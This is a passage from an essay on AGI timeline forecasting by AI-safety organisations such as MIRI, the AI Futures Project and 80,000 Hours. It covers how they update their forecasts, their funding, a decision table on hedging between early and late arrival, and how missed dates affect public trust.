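The AI Futures Project again does best at naming in advance the observations that would change its forecasts. Until August those forecasts depended heavily on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can do, so anyone could see roughly what would change them. The project now gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, which is harder to measure. In April, under the older method, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the task length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. Because the model Claude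 Opus 4.6 impressed him, he also cut from three years to one the task length an AI would have to reach before a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones.

The shorter doubling time is based on measurements, but the shorter task changes the threshold being forecast. Cutting the required task from three years to one removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that alone would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total change of roughly a year and a half. The project published both changes, so readers can adjust for them. CRN gave no reason when it moved its dates in 2008.

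80,000 Hours could follow this practice fairly easily. One reader of its announcement suggested that it commit to returning to the broader programme if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. MIRI doubts that such signs exist. It expects AI to cross thresholds suddenly, so new advances will not make the remaining distance any clearer. If so, MIRI would learn very little from a quiet decade, and outsiders could not learn that its expectation was mistaken until the twenty years were up.

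MIRI does better on funding. It asks for money because it thinks superintelligence would be lethal and the world is unprepared, and both claims could still be true if a forecast date passed. It also aims to hold two years' spending in reserve so that it can start long projects. Its fundraiser in December 2025 raised $3.4 million, short of a $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported gifts of $2.9 million and $10 million. Together with the $10 million it expected to have in hand, that is about three years' spending at the $8 million it had budgeted for 2026. CRN lived on small grants and had no comparable reserve. But nearly four-fifths of MIRI's new money came from two donors, and it would be vulnerable if either lost interest.

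80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, when most of its staff expected AGI to arrive much later. A long delay would therefore leave its interest in AI intact but undermine the decision to neglect nearly everything else.

None of the four organizations has formally sorted its work by how much each part depends on AI arriving early, but outsiders can make a fair attempt. MIRI's research on how inspectors could monitor AI chips and PauseAI's arguments for a treaty would be as useful in 2040 as they are now. The AI Futures Project's scenario set in 2027 will be out of date by 2028, but its proposals for regulation need not be. 80,000 Hours has a careers guide that does not depend on an early date and a headhunting service, restarted to fill urgent AI jobs, that partly does.

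### The argument over hedging

Some people think that preparing for a late arrival is a mistake. If AGI comes in 2028, a doctoral student who finishes in 2031 will be too late to help. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argued that because the whole world is at stake, people should treat the date by which there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI as their deadline, rather than the median date. He put that date in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that a clearer warning may never come, so people who wait for certainty will not act at all. On this view, it is better to risk some wasted effort and embarrassment by preparing too early than to prepare too late, which could be fatal.

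The 2026 deadline has nearly passed, but that is weak evidence against the forecast, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. The problem is the rule, which sets the deadline at the date by which AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If the chance were 10 per cent every year, the deadline would always be the current year, although the median arrival date would be six or seven years away. People who followed the rule would always choose the work that produced results soonest, and would never train a researcher or build an institution.

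Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates, because even forecasters who expect AI soon allow a substantial chance that it will take much longer. He wants immediate precautions against an early arrival, along with preparation for a late one, which would happen in a very different world. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, reported that Ord's own median date is 2038.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written by one of its researchers, supports some of this, though it is more pessimistic. It accepts a strong chance of disaster within a few years but expects the slower futures to be the ones that go well, so somebody should plan for them. In those futures, people would have to deal with climate change and conflict between countries without a superintelligence to do it for them.

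An example shows where the two sides differ. An organization can choose a hurried plan, such as a public campaign, or a patient one, such as training researchers. The invented numbers measure how much good each plan would do. "Early" means AGI arrives within five years.

| | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried plan | 10 | 3 |
| Patient plan | 2 | 9 |

If p is the chance of an early arrival, the hurried plan is worth 10p + 3(1 − p) and the patient plan 2p + 9(1 − p). They are equal when

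8p = 6(1 − p), so p = 6/14 ≈ 0.43

The organization should hurry if the probability of AI arriving early is above 43 per cent, and be patient if it is lower. Kokotajlo should therefore hurry, since his median forecast is about three years away, but Ord, whose median is twelve years away, should probably not.

Colbourn would reject the table because it treats the two kinds of mistake as about equally bad. If everything in the early column counted five times as much, the hurried plan would score 50 there and the patient plan 10. Hurrying would then be the better choice whenever the probability of early arrival was above 6/46, or 13 per cent, and Ord might well have to hurry too.

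That multiplication needs a justification other than the size of the disaster, since human extinction would be as bad in 2045 as in 2029. The justification has to be how much difference the organization can make in each case, which the research group Forethought calls leverage in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on its dangers, so each of them may make more difference, but they will have less time and will not finish slow projects. Forethought does not think it obvious which effect is larger, as the paper's title indicates.

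The effort can also be split. If the first half of a budget does more good than the second, a half-and-half plan might score 8 for an early arrival and 7 for a late one. With the original table, this plan beats both pure plans when p is between 25 and 67 per cent. With the early column multiplied by five, it does so when p is between about 6 and 29 per cent. If both halves did equal good, the split plan's score would be the average of the other two, and one of the pure plans would always be at least as good.

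A person who opposes hedging has to believe either that an early arrival is quite likely or that half an effort achieves little. The second belief is reasonable for a small organization. 80,000 Hours said it did not have enough staff to cover both AI and other subjects well. It invited others to take over the subjects it dropped, so the wider movement can still hedge if somebody does.

With either set of numbers, someone who thought nanofactories had a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2020 should have chosen the patient plan, which for CRN was the feasibility study.

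### What a missed date does to trust

Kokotajlo's revised forecast of January 2026 gives some early evidence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with new dates in the 2030s, though it also quoted him saying that his dates had been later than 2027 from the start. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

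The group invited some of this reaction by putting a year in the scenario's title. Kokotajlo has since said that *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better, although other people think the scenario would then have attracted less notice. The MIRI researcher who reviewed *AI 2027* expected the reaction, because a story built from the most likely next step at each point leaves out the wars, scandals and new laws that delay real projects, and so would seem too fast in hindsight. The researcher wished the group had made this warning more prominent.

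Newspaper coverage does not show whether the public trusts AI forecasters less, but there is better evidence on weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. But those residents had heard many warnings and could learn how often they came true, whereas few people have followed a forecast of AGI from beginning to end.

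MIRI's history suggests that a group can survive its early mistakes. Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology and superhuman AI had all proved wrong by the end of 2020. In 2025 his book with Soares was a *New York Times* bestseller, and MIRI's fundraiser was the largest in its history. About 195 of the 350 or so donors were new, and some may never have heard of the old forecasts. AI had also improved so much by then that the old dates hardly seemed to matter.

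CRN could not recover in this way because molecular manufacturing hardly advanced as the forecast dates passed. If AI progress stalled for several years around 2030, groups that had relied on a date would be in much the same position. Groups that had published probabilities could show how likely they had thought a late arrival was.
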